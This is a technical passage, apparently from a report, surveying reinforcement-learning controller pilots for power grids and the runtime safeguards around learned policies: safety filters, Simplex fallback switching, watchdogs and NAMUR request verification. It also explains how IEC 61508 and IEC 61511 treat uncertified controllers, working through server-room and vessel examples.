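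This evidence comes from one short state news agency article about a pilot that the grid company itself runs. The article also says local use of renewable energy rose by about 32% in a year. New solar panels or a sunnier spring could explain some of that rise, and the article includes no comparison with a conventional controller.

Other Chinese cities have dispatch assistants that sound similar but do much less on their own. In Hangzhou, an operator types in a problem, such as a 220 kV substation close to overload, and the software proposes a new arrangement. Operators then issue the orders, and one of them estimates that the software saves at least half an hour (张, 张 and 张, 2026, *电网调度效率提升三倍，供电能力提升近两成 迎峰度夏，杭州来了位AI调度员*). In Xiong'an, a system on trial since February 2026 produces plans for serious faults within a minute, but each instruction must pass a safety check and be confirmed by a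 person (李, 2026, *雄安有个“电力智能管家”*). Neither article describes the software as RL.

Government programmes may lead to more use of AI in controlling power grids. On 1 December 2026, China's energy regulator published a list of 93 AI projects, including a system for controlling the grids of very large cities (徐 and 张, 2026, *国网浙江电力6个项目入选国家能源局“人工智能+”能源试点项目清单*). The US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission, a national AI research programme launched in November 2025, includes grid modernisation among its goals. Neither selection for China's list nor inclusion in the Genesis Mission is evidence that a controller works.

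Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, has worked on emergency load shedding in its HADREC project, and its published tests used simulated grids. In Germany, researchers worked with the energy company E.ON on overloads in low-voltage networks. RWTH Aachen's *Paper on AI in low-voltage grids accepted at SEST 2026* (2026) describes a study of how well an RL method copes with uncertainty and does not mention field use. L2RPN includes batteries among its controls, but it does not test RL on a real battery.

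| Project | Task | Status | RL? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State Grid, Jiangsu | Voltage | Simulation on live data; outcome of closed-loop pilot undocumented | Yes |
| ISO New England | Voltage | Simulation | Yes |
| L2RPN and AI4RealNet (RTE, TenneT) | Rerouting, redispatch, storage | Simulation | Some entries |
| PNNL's HADREC | Emergency load shedding | Simulation | Yes |
| RWTH Aachen and E.ON | Low-voltage overloads | Robustness study | Yes |
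| Hangzhou and Xiong'an | Rerouting, fault response | Advice | Not described as RL |
| State Grid, Xinchang | Reverse power flow | Closed-loop pilot on a distribution grid | Yes |

None of these projects documents a learned policy controlling a transmission grid in closed loop for a sustained period. A grid company could be running such a policy without publishing the results, but nobody can assess a controller without that evidence.

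### Why grids lag behind cooling

A data centre operator who doubts a controller can increase the cooling, but a grid operator has no similarly safe option. Disconnecting customers protects the equipment but causes the outages that the operator wants to avoid, and doing nothing failed in 612 of the 764 practice scenarios that Krame Kadurha and colleagues ran. A conventional fallback controller would have to take over in the middle of a disturbance, from whatever state the learned policy had left the grid in.

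The most important events in grid operation are often the rarest. Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues (2021), in *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms*, note that an operator may go a whole career without performing some critical tasks. Operators still train for these tasks, but a policy that learns from logs may have no examples of them, because an event that happens once in ten years on average is missing from about 74% of three-year logs. A simulator can produce such events, but only the kinds its designers thought of. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) says that RL methods for grids do well in normal conditions but often break down during rare failures or on unfamiliar network layouts.

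No operator would let a program learn by switching a region's circuit breakers at random, as Google did with the fans and valves on its server floor. But unlike building engineers, grid researchers can use the detailed, well-tested network models that control centres already have. The Jiangsu program trained on the same type of power-flow calculation that operators use every day. These calculations describe a grid that has settled down, not the seconds after a fault, so voltage control and rerouting are more promising uses than emergency load shedding.

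Control-room staff are also justifiably slow to accept new tools. Cassiadoro and colleagues, drawing on decades of control-room experience, say a tool has to be accurate, available around the clock and easy to override by hand. *Reinforcement Learning for Power-Flow Network Analysis* (2026) reports that researchers increasingly combine RL with conventional optimisation to make it dependable.

Finally, the network itself keeps changing as lines go out for maintenance, faults occur and new solar farms connect. Shi and colleagues tested 30 combinations of failures on the simplified New England model, which has about 3,400 branches and therefore about 5.8 million possible pairs of branch failures. Many of these pairs would be harmless, but the harmful ones still have to be identified.

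The Jiangsu team updated its policy twice a week to keep up with change, so an approval that took more than a few days would always be for an old version.

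## Safeguards placed around a learned controller

Engineers can leave a learned policy uncertified and rely on simpler safeguards around it, as Google did with the layered checks on its cooling controller. These safeguards stay the same when the policy changes, but engineers have to justify the limits, models, sensors and fallback controller they rely on.

A small example helps to compare these safeguards. A server room is at 26.5 °C and must stay at or below 27 °C. In each control step the servers add 1.2 °C, and each percentage point of fan speed $u$ removes 0.02 °C:

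$$T_{\text{next}} = T + 1.2 - 0.02\,u$$

A learned policy proposes a fan speed of 30%, which would bring the room to 27.1 °C. At 60% the temperature would hold steady, and at 100% it would fall by 0.8 °C per step.

| Safeguard | What it needs to know | What it stops | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Range limit | Lowest and highest acceptable value of a command | Absurd values, such as a fan speed of 400% | Values in range but wrong for the moment, such as 30% here |
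| Rate limit | Largest acceptable change per step | Sudden jumps that strain equipment | Slow drift to a bad value |
| Action mask | Which actions are forbidden in each state | Known mistakes, such as restarting a chiller too soon | Harm from permitted actions |
| Safety filter | The plant's state, a model of its response and the size of the model's errors | Actions that the model predicts will break a limit | Anything the model leaves out |
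| Watchdog timer | How long the plant can wait for a command | A crashed or disconnected controller | Wrong commands that arrive on time |
| Smooth handover | The last command sent to the equipment | Jolts when control changes hands | A bad last command, which it carries over |
| Fallback controller | The states from which it can recover | Continued operation under a faulty policy | Takeovers that come too late |

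### Checks on single commands

A plant's control system can check each value from an outside program before using it. NAMUR, an association of automation users in the process industry, set out a standard interface for this in its November 2024 recommendation NE 194. As NAMUR describes it, the control system tests incoming data and commands against configurable limits, rates of change and freeze times (how long a value may stay constant before the system treats it as stuck). NAMUR had model predictive control (MPC) and similar programs in mind, but the checks suit a learned policy equally well because they don't depend on how a program computed its command.

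When the policy chooses between separate actions, such as starting or stopping a chiller, engineers can use an action mask. It removes forbidden options before the policy chooses. If $m(s,a)$ is 1 for a permitted action and 0 for a forbidden one, the masked policy is

$$\pi_m(a \mid s) = \frac{m(s,a)\,\pi(a \mid s)}{\sum_b m(s,b)\,\pi(b \mid s)}$$

Suppose a policy gives a probability of 60% to starting a second chiller, 30% to changing nothing and 10% to stopping the first. If the second chiller stopped too recently to restart, the mask removes that option and the probabilities of the other two rise to 75% and 25%.

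Masks work for rules about actions, but not for limits on readings such as water temperature, because enforcing those limits requires predicting the reading. Conflicting rules can also leave the controller with no allowed action, as sometimes happened at Trane's plants, so engineers need to specify what it does in that case.

### The safety filter

A safety filter uses a model to predict the result of the policy's proposal. If the result would break a limit, the filter substitutes the closest action that would not:

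$$\min_{u}\ \lvert u - u_{\text{policy}} \rvert \quad \text{subject to} \quad T + 1.2 - 0.02\,u \le 27, \quad 0 \le u \le 100$$

At 26.5 °C, the first condition becomes $27.7 - 0.02\,u \le 27$, so the fan must run at 35% or more. The policy proposed 30%, so the filter returns 35%. The filter would have left a proposal of 45% unchanged.

If the model may be wrong by 0.3 °C, the filter has to use the worst case, so the condition becomes $28.0 - 0.02\,u \le 27$ and the filter returns a fan speed of 50%. At that speed the fan uses nearly three times as much power as at 35%.

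Published data suggest that 0.3 °C is optimistic. *Toward Physics-Guided Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Green Data Center Cooling Control* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tested filters on a simulated data hall with a limit of 32 °C. In the worst case, an RL policy protected only by a penalty for overheating broke the limit more than 1,000 times in 50 simulated days, or in over a fifth of its decisions. The team then trained the policy to imitate a conventional controller before reinforcement learning began, and added a filter. Together these changes cut violations by 94.5 to 99%, leaving 10 to 55 of every 1,000 violations.

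The filter's model was the difficult part. As in the Google and Trane trials, ordinary logs were not enough to train an accurate neural network. The team also needed data from random actions, including some that overheated the hall, and no operator would collect such data in a working data centre. The team therefore used physics. In its simplest version, the temperature settles at

$$T = T_{\text{in}} + \frac{c\,P}{F}$$

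where $T_{\text{in}}$ is the supply-air temperature, $P$ is the servers' power, $F$ is the airflow and $c$ is a constant fitted to ordinary logs. Halving the airflow doubles the temperature rise, whether or not the logs contain an example. A version that also calculated how fast the hall warms had an average error of just under 0.9 °C. In the server-room example, a 0.9 °C margin would raise the fan speed to 80%, and errors larger than the average would still get through.

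Checking only the next step can also leave the filter with no good option later. Suppose the fan is running at 30% and can speed up by at most 10 percentage points per step. The filter returns 35%, and the room reaches 27.0 °C. At the next step the fan can reach only 45%, which takes the room to 27.3 °C. Even the fastest possible response, 40% and then 50%, would have ended at 27.1 °C, so the filter needed to act before the room reached 26.5 °C.

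Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, solve this by planning $N$ steps ahead:

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \lVert u_{\text{policy}} - u_0 \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_{i+1} = f(x_i,u_i),\quad x_i \in X_i,\quad u_i \in U_i,\quad x_N \in S$$

Here $x_i$ is the predicted state after $i$ steps, and $X_i$ and $U_i$ are the permitted states and commands. $S$ is a set of states in which a known controller can keep the plant safe indefinitely. In the server room, $S$ could include any temperature up to 27 °C with the fan already at 60% or more.

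Only the first command in the plan needs to resemble the policy's proposal, and the rest is a fallback. The permitted sets shrink with each step to allow for growing prediction errors. If the filter later finds no new plan of full length, the previous plan still leads to $S$, provided the model was right. Wabersich and Zeilinger demonstrated the method on a simulated pendulum, which is much simpler than a chemical plant.

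### Switching to a simpler controller

The Simplex architecture takes control away from the policy instead of correcting its commands. Crenshaw (2008) traces it to a 2001 paper by the computer scientist Lui Sha, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Normally, a complex, unverified controller runs the plant. A decision module checks its commands and switches to a simple, verified controller before recovery becomes impossible.

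*Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) explains when to switch to the simple controller, using the example of a rover whose simple controller can only brake. At speed $v$ and deceleration $a$, the rover needs a distance of $v^2/(2a)$ to stop, which is 2 m at 2 m/s and 1 m/s². If the decision module waits to switch until an obstacle is 1.5 m away, the rover will hit it even if the brakes work. The states from which the simple controller can still prevent an accident form its recoverable region, and the decision module has to switch before the rover leaves this region.

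*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) calculates the switching boundary for a simulated microgrid, a small local electricity network. An RL-trained neural network controls voltage through the inverter that connects solar panels to the microgrid. The fallback is a droop controller, a type of proportional controller common in power systems.

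They first looked for a *barrier certificate*, a function $h(x)$ of the grid's state. It is negative in every unsafe state, and under the droop controller it never drops from positive to negative. A positive value therefore proves that the droop controller can still take over safely. Before each step of length $\eta$, the decision module estimates the value of $h$ that the network's command $u$ would produce:

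$$\hat{h}(x,u) = h(x) + \eta\,\dot{h}(x,u) + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\,\ddot{h}(x,u) + \dots$$

The module uses only the first few terms, and $\lambda(u)$ is the largest error this can cause. The module switches to the droop controller if $\hat{h}(x,u) - \lambda(u) \le 0$, or if any variable could leave its operating range within the step.

For the server room, $h = 27 - T$ works because full fan speed always cools the room. At 26.5 °C, $h$ is 0.5, and a fan speed of 30% would lower $h$ to −0.1, so the fallback takes over. If the fallback runs the fan at 100%, the room cools to 25.7 °C, whereas the filter without a margin would have let the room warm to exactly 27 °C.

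Damare and colleagues proved that their rules keep the grid safe if it starts in a recoverable state. In their simulations, the grid stayed safe even when they attacked the neural network. But $\lambda$ covers only the error from using a few terms, so the proof still depends on an accurate model of the grid.

Few plants have such a convenient $h$. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, describe Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, which calculates how far from the limit the best possible control could keep the plant:

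$$V(x) = \sup_{u}\ \min_{\tau \ge 0}\ l(x(\tau))$$

Here $l$ is the distance to the limit and becomes negative once the plant crosses it. The boundary lies where $V = 0$. The standard calculation covers a grid of possible states. With 100 points per variable, two variables need 10,000 points and five need 10 billion. The policy at Trane's plants used 50 readings. For systems with many variables, Wang, Cohen and colleagues prefer methods that train a neural network to approximate the certificate. The safety argument then depends on another neural network, which also has to be verified.

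*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) compares the drawbacks of different switching rules in operation. A formula prepared in advance, like the one for the microgrid, is quick to evaluate but can be overcautious. A stored safe region of fixed shape can also be overcautious, making the fallback controller take over when it doesn't need to. Calculating the region while the plant runs avoids many needless takeovers, but the calculation may finish too late. The paper's method prepares regions for several fallback controllers in advance and combines them to suit current conditions. On a wheeled robot, each decision took at most 4.13 milliseconds, less than a tenth of the control period. A chiller plant that makes a decision every five minutes has far more time, so the speed of the calculation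 matters less there than the accuracy of its model.

### Handing over control

A watchdog timer covers the case where the policy's computer crashes and the decision module has no new command to check. The policy's program sends a regular signal that restarts a countdown in the plant's control system, and the fallback takes over if the countdown reaches zero. If the computer crashes at 25.2 °C with the fan at 30%, the room reaches its limit in three steps, so the countdown must be shorter than three steps. The signal should come from the same calculation that produces the commands, because a separate communications program could keep sending it after the policy has stopped.

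NE 194 includes a watchdog and specifies how an outside program takes and gives up control. According to NAMUR, it defines sequences for switching on and off, permission to write to each variable, and fallback logic. It also covers cases where the program controls only some of its usual variables.

A PID loop that takes over with hours of accumulated error can jolt the equipment, so engineers reset its integral term at handover. For example, if the fan is at 50% and the proportional term contributes 10%, they set the integral term to 40%.

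Starting the PID loop smoothly from the policy's last command is right for a planned handover but can be dangerous in an emergency. If the last cooling command was 30%, the PID loop also starts at 30%, and the server room overheats. An emergency takeover should jump straight to a safe value, even if that is hard on the equipment.

Some designs blend the two controllers' commands instead, as *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) proposes. If the policy commands 30% fan speed and gets 90% of the weight, and the fallback commands full speed and gets 10%, the fan runs at 37% and the room reaches 26.96 °C, which leaves almost no margin for error. Jäger and colleagues warn that two controllers' commands can also cancel each other out, which makes blended control harder to prove safe.

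Returning control too soon can start a cycle in which the policy causes the same problem, loses control and gets it back again. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) uses a minimum dwell time, which keeps the fallback in charge until the system has settled. Damare and colleagues instead return control when the grid is unlikely to need another switch for $m$ steps:

$$h(x) \ge m\,\eta\,\lvert \dot{h}(x) \rvert$$

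Every variable must be far enough from its operating bounds to stay inside them for $m$ steps. For example, if the server room is 1.5 °C below its limit and its temperature is changing by 0.3 °C per step, it will take at least five steps to reach the limit at that rate.

### NAMUR's verification of request

A policy often runs on a computer outside the plant's control network. NAMUR's Open Architecture lets outside programs read plant data through a one-way link, while the core control system continues to run the plant. Any change they request has to pass through a procedure called *verification of request*, which NAMUR published as NE 178 in March 2025.

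Zhao, Schoon and colleagues (2026), in *An Edge–Native Industrial Verification of Request System*, built the procedure on one industrial computer and connected it to a laboratory plant. A request to run a stirrer at 700 revolutions per minute goes through six steps:

1. **Authentication and authorisation** establish who sent the request and whether that sender may change the stirrer's speed.
2. **Request verification** checks that the message is complete and valid.
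3. **Mapping** finds the control-system parameter that sets the speed. It rejects any type of request that isn't on a prepared list, much as an action mask would.
4. **Propagation** holds the request in a queue, with urgent requests first.
5. **Acceptance** checks whether the plant is ready, including whether required staff are present.
6. **Mapping verification** calculates the new value and compares it with the permitted range before the system writes it to the plant.

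If a request changes several parameters, the system makes either all the changes or none. The sender learns whether the request succeeded, but the feedback does not reveal how the plant works internally, according to Valve World Expo's *Newly published NE178 NAMUR Open Architecture Verification of Request*.

The system carried out one valid request and handled seven faulty ones correctly. Operators sent the requests by hand, so the test provides no evidence about a learned policy that sends requests all day. Zhao and colleagues also report that industry has not yet fully implemented NE 178. The recommendation doesn't specify how to carry out each step, so two plants can follow it and still have checks of very different quality.

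The policy's request for 30% fan speed could pass all six steps, since it comes from an authorised sender and lies within the permitted range. To stop it, the plant owner would need a rule based on the room's temperature. *Modelling of NOA 178 Verification of Request concept* (Pakala and Diedrich, 2024) includes such a rule for a water tank. The system blocks a request to close the inlet valve if the water level is below the midpoint between its minimum and maximum. A safety filter could serve as a more general check at the same stage.

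Relative changes are risky because the current value can change while a request waits in the queue. For example, a policy might request a 30% increase when a motor is running at 50 revolutions per minute, which should bring it to 65. If an operator raises the speed to 60 before the request is applied, the motor will go to 78 instead. Requesting an absolute speed would avoid this, though that speed could still be out of date. In Zhao and colleagues' design, an optimiser installed on the same computer as the checks skips the first step because the system treats it as trusted by default. A plant owner should probably not extend that trust to a learned policy.

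### How the safeguards fail

A safety filter can fail even when its model is only slightly wrong. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, add a second calculation that always has a solution and guides the plant back to states where the filter works again. This helps after a small error, but the plant may already have crossed a limit by then.

An equipment fault can invalidate both the model and the fallback at once. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex* that a physical failure can change a plant so much that the original Simplex design no longer works. Suppose a slipping belt halves the server room fan's cooling. The filter's cautious choice of 50% now takes the room to 27.2 °C. Even with the fallback running the fan at 100%, the room warms by 0.2 °C per step and passes its limit on the third step. By then the operator needs a second fan or fewer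 running servers, which software that controls only this fan can't provide.

A faulty sensor can cause errors in the policy, the filter and the fallback together if they all use it. If the sensor reads 26.0 °C when the room is at 26.5 °C, the filter with its 0.3 °C margin accepts any fan speed from 25% upwards. The policy's 30% passes, and the room reaches 27.1 °C. If the reading stays at 26.0 °C, the filter accepts 30% at every step while the room gets hotter. A freeze-time check would eventually catch a stuck sensor, but not one that reads half a degree low and otherwise behaves normally. A second sensor for the filter would help if the control system raises an alarm when the two disagree. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) says a filter needs up-to-date estimates of the plant's state with justified error bounds, and a fallback in case its optimisation fails.

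The safeguards may share a computer with the policy. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. An operating system crash can also stop the decision module and the fallback. This risk matters more now that Yokogawa offers the option of running a policy inside the field controller. Hazardous plants therefore also need a safety system that is independent of the control system.

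Researchers disagree about how much safety filters wear out equipment. Jäger and colleagues say that small fluctuations near a limit can turn a filter's correction on and off rapidly, which wears out actuators. Wang, Cohen and colleagues associate this chatter with hard switching and describe optimised corrections as smooth. Both can be right, because a smooth formula can still amplify noise. In the server room, a 0.1 °C flicker in the temperature reading changes the required fan speed by 5 percentage points, while a hard switch to a full-speed fallback would change it by 70 points. Filtering therefore looks gentler on the fan, although either method may need a smoothed measurement or a small gap between the thresholds for starting and stopping an intervention.

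The Yokkaichi column relies on human operators as its fallback, and they can be the weakest kind. Zhao and colleagues count relieving operators of manual changes as a benefit of their system, which it is in normal operation. But an operator who has not made such changes for a year may have to take over during a disturbance, when the job is hardest. Simulator training and scheduled periods without the policy can help. Switching regularly between policy and fallback, as in the Trane trials but less often, would give operators practice and show whether the fallback still suits the plant, though it would lose some of the policy's savings.

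## How IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 treat an uncertified controller

The owner of a hazardous plant has to show how much each safeguard reduces the risk, usually by following two standards from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). IEC 61508 covers electronic and programmable safety systems in any industry, and IEC 61511 adapts it to chemical works, refineries and other process plants. Neither requires the controller that runs the plant to be certified if other equipment keeps people safe when the controller fails. A learned policy can therefore run a chemical plant without being certified, but the other equipment may then have to be better.

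### Safety functions and their grades

IEC 61508 first appeared in 1998. It has seven parts, and anyone who claims to comply must follow the first four. Suppliers use it to certify safety products, while plant owners and the firms that build their systems use IEC 61511, according to *Functional Safety*, a Norwegian university course text (Lundteigen, 2026).

The analysis starts with the plant, whatever kind of controller it has. Engineers list hazardous events, such as a vessel bursting, and estimate how often each would happen with the existing equipment. If an estimate is higher than the company or the authorities accept, the engineers add protection until it is acceptable. They then assign each safety function a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, according to how much of the reduction it must provide.

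A trip that closes a fuel valve at high pressure may do nothing for years, so engineers measure how likely it is to fail when a demand arrives. Other functions work all the time, as in much railway signalling, and a failure can cause an accident directly. For those, the measure is dangerous failures per hour. IEC (2003) sets out both sets of bands in the first edition of IEC 61511's main part:

| SIL | Probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction factor | Dangerous failures per hour (continuous mode) |
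| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The risk reduction factor is one divided by the probability of failure on demand. A fuel trip that fails once in 50 demands makes the accident 50 times rarer, so the trip falls in SIL 1.

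### Random failures and design errors

Engineers can calculate the likelihood of only some of the failures that count towards these figures. A relay wearing out is a random hardware failure. Data from thousands of identical relays show how often that happens, and a second relay can take over when the first fails. A mistake in the specification or the program causes a systematic failure. This occurs whenever the triggering conditions do, and a second computer running the same program fails in the same way at the same moment. According to a note beneath the bands, engineers can assess many systematic causes only qualitatively.

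IEC 61508 therefore controls systematic failures through rules on how engineers specify, write and check software. According to CASS (2023), guidance for assessors from a British certification scheme, each software requirement has to be precise, unambiguous and testable on its own, and an assessor should be able to trace any piece of code back to a safety requirement. A specification in structured ordinary language may be enough at SIL 1 and 2. At SIL 3 the assessor also looks for evidence that the specification covers every possible system state, and at SIL 4 the standard highly recommends formal methods, which express the specification in mathematics.

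A frozen policy's bad commands are systematic failures in this sense. An assessor can't trace them far, because the closest thing to a specification is the reward, which describes what the policy should achieve over time but not what it must do when the tank is at 85 °C and one pump is out of service. There is also no single parameter in the network that corresponds to a requirement.

Engineers once had similar objections to ordinary software. Lundteigen recounts that when programmable controllers arrived in the 1980s, many specialists wanted to keep safety logic in hardwired relays because they thought software was opaque, could hide faults for years and was too easy to change. IEC 61508 grew out of the effort to find safe ways of using software anyway. Software became acceptable because engineers could write down what it should do and check the code against that. The objections to learned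 policies may also prove temporary, but according to Ladkin's *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (2024), how to carry out such a check for machine learning in safety-critical use is still an open question.

### How an uncertified controller gets in

IEC 61511 doesn't require the basic process control system (BPCS) to meet a SIL. An owner who leaves the BPCS outside the standard must keep it separate and independent enough that its failures can't compromise the safety instrumented system (SIS). The learned policy at Yokkaichi was deployed this way, with the existing interlocks and emergency shutdown devices left in place.

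The two systems can be independent and still exchange data. They may even share a sensor or a valve if the owner can show that the overall risk is acceptable, but a single fault in a shared device can both create a hazard and disable the protection against it. For example, a level sensor that reads too low could lead the policy to overfill a vessel, and a high-level trip that used the same sensor would not respond. Separate sensors can also fail together if the same deposit plugs both of their connections to the vessel, so the engineers have to consider common causes of failure too.

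This route is not available if the policy runs in the safety controller. Any software there that could harm a safety function counts as part of the safety instrumented system (SIS) and must meet the highest safety integrity level (SIL) of the functions it could affect. For example, a policy that only reduces steam use would need the same evidence as the emergency shutdown if it could affect that shutdown.

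A controller also cannot remain uncertified if nothing else prevents the accident. Lundteigen notes that a control function falls within functional safety when safety depends on it during normal operation. The scope of ISO/IEC TR 5469 includes the permitted arrangement, in which conventional safety functions protect equipment that AI controls.

### The 10⁻⁵ rule

IEC 61511 limits how reliable an owner may assume an uncertified controller to be. Under clause 8.2.2 of the 2003 edition, the dangerous failure rate of a BPCS that places demands on a protection layer "shall not be assumed to be better than" 10⁻⁵ per hour. The 2016 edition has nearly the same rule. Ed Marszal, president of the safety consultancy Kenexis, reads it out in the firm's podcast: the average frequency of dangerous BPCS failures "as an initiating source shall not be assumed to be less than" 10⁻⁵ per hour.

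The number comes from the table of bands, where 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour is the boundary of SIL 1 in continuous mode. An owner who claims a lower rate is in effect claiming to have a SIL 1 controller. Marszal, who has sat on the US committee for the standard since 1994, says the owner then has to design, test and maintain the control loop accordingly.

A year has 8,760 hours, so the limit is 0.0876 failures a year, or one in about eleven years. Most companies round it to 0.1. Marszal says engineers complain about this rule more than any other in the standard, and he agrees that it is pessimistic. At 0.1 a year, a small plant with 100 loops would have ten dangerous failures annually, which is more than he thinks plants have. He accepts the figure partly because staff can often change an ordinary control loop without a formal change procedure, which introduces human errors that hardware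 statistics don't include.

Decades of experience justify this pessimism for PID loops, but that experience doesn't extend to a learned policy. The rule only prevents an owner from assuming a failure rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour; it doesn't ensure that an unfamiliar controller will do that well. Instrumentation Tools' *Process control systems* lists the usual support for a claimed rate: operating experience in a similar application, reliability analysis or data from industry databases. For a policy trained on one distillation column, there is barely any operating experience or industry data, and reliability analysis works best for random hardware failures.

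### What a worse controller costs

Suppose that a control failure could burst a vessel, and the company tolerates this at most once in 10,000 years, or $10^{-4}$ times a year. An alarm that prompts an operator to act makes the accident ten times rarer. The safety function has to supply the rest:

$$R = \frac{f_d}{f_{\text{tol}}\,R_{\text{other}}} = \frac{0.0876}{10^{-4} \times 10} = 87.6$$

Here $f_d$ is how often the controller causes a demand, $f_{\text{tol}}$ is the tolerable frequency of the accident and $R_{\text{other}}$ is the reduction from the other layer. The required factor of 87.6 falls in SIL 1. If the learned policy causes demands more often, the requirement rises in proportion:

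| Demands compared with the 10⁻⁵ rule | Demands per year | Required risk reduction | SIL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same | 0.0876 | 87.6 | 1 |
| 1.2 times | 0.105 | 105 | 2 |
| 10 times | 0.876 | 876 | 2 |
| 100 times | 8.76 | 8,760 | 3 |

As the second row shows, an increase of about 14% in demands is enough to move this function from SIL 1 to SIL 2, which can change the hardware required. Under the 2003 edition, for example, a programmable safety controller in which 60 to 90% of failures are either safe or detected needs a spare channel at SIL 2 but not at SIL 1.

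If nobody notices the increase in demands, the plant becomes more dangerous. At 0.0876 demands a year, a safety function built to reduce risk by a factor of 90 would keep the accident frequency just below the tolerable limit. At ten times as many demands, the accident would happen almost once in 1,000 years instead of once in 10,000, even though every component still passed its tests.

A policy can cause more demands without anything breaking. If it saves energy by running closer to a limit, it leaves less room for disturbances, so cold rain or a sticking valve that was once harmless may trip the shutdown. At Trane's plant, the learned policy held the supply water exactly at its upper limit. This was efficient for a chiller, but running a reactor that way could let ordinary sensor noise cause demands. Engineers who estimate $f_d$ from component failure rates would miss these demands.

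A policy could also cause fewer demands than the controller it replaced, because it reacts every few seconds or minutes without fatigue. But under IEC 61511, however steady the policy is, the owner can't assume fewer than 0.0876 demands a year without qualifying it as a safety-critical controller. An uncertified policy can therefore make the safety function more expensive than this baseline, but not cheaper.

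If the required risk reduction factor exceeds 10,000, the owner must reconsider the application under clause 9.2.5 of the current edition, which Kenexis covers in another episode. In the example, this happens when the policy causes more than ten demands a year.

### Nobody can measure the demand rate in advance

Engineers need $f_d$ for the calculation before the policy goes into service, but there is no accepted way to measure it for a learned policy. The obvious candidate is to estimate it from operating history. Part 7 of IEC 61508, in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional Safety of Electrical/Electronic/Programmable Electronic Safety-Related Systems* (2009), addresses the related question of how long a software module must run without failing before engineers can trust it. To show with 95% confidence that a module fails less than once in 100 years, they need 300 years of operation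 without a failure. To show with 99.9% confidence that it fails less than once in 100,000 years, they need 690,000 years.

These figures follow from a simple formula. If failures occur at random at a constant rate $\lambda$, the failure-free time needed to show that rate with confidence $C$ is

$$t = \frac{-\ln(1-C)}{\lambda}$$

At 95% confidence the numerator is about 3, so showing that a policy meets the 10⁻⁵ rule would take 300,000 hours, or 34 years, without a dangerous failure. The first Yokkaichi test lasted 840 hours. On its own, a clean run in that test shows only that the rate is probably below 31 dangerous failures a year. Four clean years would lower that limit to 0.75 a year, and the safety function in the example would then need a risk reduction factor of 750, which is SIL 2.

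Thirty-four plants could in principle collect the same evidence in one year. But IEC 61508-7 counts operating experience only if the module's specification hasn't changed and engineers know what demands it faced, and learned policies rarely meet those conditions. Engineers train each policy for its own plant, and even the operating hours at Yokkaichi may cover more than one version of the policy.

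Simulation can cover thousands of years of operation in a few days, but the results may not carry over to the real plant, as at Darmstadt. Modellers are also most likely to leave out the disturbances that matter most here. A trial in which the policy makes proposals while operators stay in charge, like the six-month one at ENEOS Materials, gives better evidence of how the policy handles real measurements. But the plant follows the operators' actions, so the trial doesn't show where the policy's own mistakes would have taken the plant.

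An owner can avoid the problem by assuming a pessimistic demand rate and paying for a safety function that can handle it. If the policy caused one demand a year, the function in the example would need a risk reduction factor of 1,000, which is still just within SIL 2. That seems more honest than entering 0.1 because the company's manual lists it for control loops. The owner can also check the assumption in service, since a second demand in the first year would suggest it was too optimistic. If the assumed rate is much higher than one demand a year, the calculation has to change, because IEC 61508 no longer treats the function as low-demand and instead measures it by failures per hour.

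### Credit for safeguards in the control system

Some safeguards around a learned policy, such as range limits and safety filters, run in the BPCS. An owner may count one as a protection layer, but the 2003 edition of IEC 61511 limits its risk reduction factor to below 10, and the 2016 edition to 10 or less. To claim more, the owner has to build the safeguard to the standard.

Kenexis illustrates the limit with a fired heater, which heats liquid flowing through tubes in a firebox. If the flow stops, the tubes can overheat and burst, so a safety function shuts off the fuel. Because restarting the heater is slow and expensive, many plants have the basic process control system (BPCS) turn the flame down to a minimum as soon as the flow drops, which often makes a full shutdown unnecessary. The owner can claim a risk reduction factor of up to 10 for this BPCS function if staff document it, test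 it and control changes to it.

The basic process control system (BPCS) can play at most two roles in any one accident scenario, and causing the accident counts as one. If a pump fails, the owner may count both the automatic minimum flame and an operator's response to a high-temperature alarm as protection, for a combined risk reduction factor of 100. If the BPCS itself caused the loss of flow, the owner may count only one of them. The minimum flame probably doesn't qualify, because it likely relies on the same flow sensor as the failed control loop.

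The second case applies whenever a learned policy in the BPCS issues the command that starts the hazardous event. In the vessel example, a safety filter worth a factor of 10 would not lower the requirement from 876 to 87.6 if the operator's alarm also runs through the BPCS, because the alarm already uses the one permitted layer. The filter would count if the other layer were outside the BPCS, such as a relief valve, and the filter had its own sensor.

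Marszal's rule of thumb is that two roles in the same control system may share its central processor but should have separate sensors, input and output cards, and final devices. His fault-tree calculations show that this arrangement can still achieve a combined factor of 100, but not 1,000. A single processor fault could disable a policy, its limits and its fallback controller together if all three run in one field controller, as Yokogawa's new release allows. A standby processor doesn't solve this. Under a note in the 2016 edition, a hot backup controller is not independent of the primary one, and a backup running the same policy would give the same bad command.

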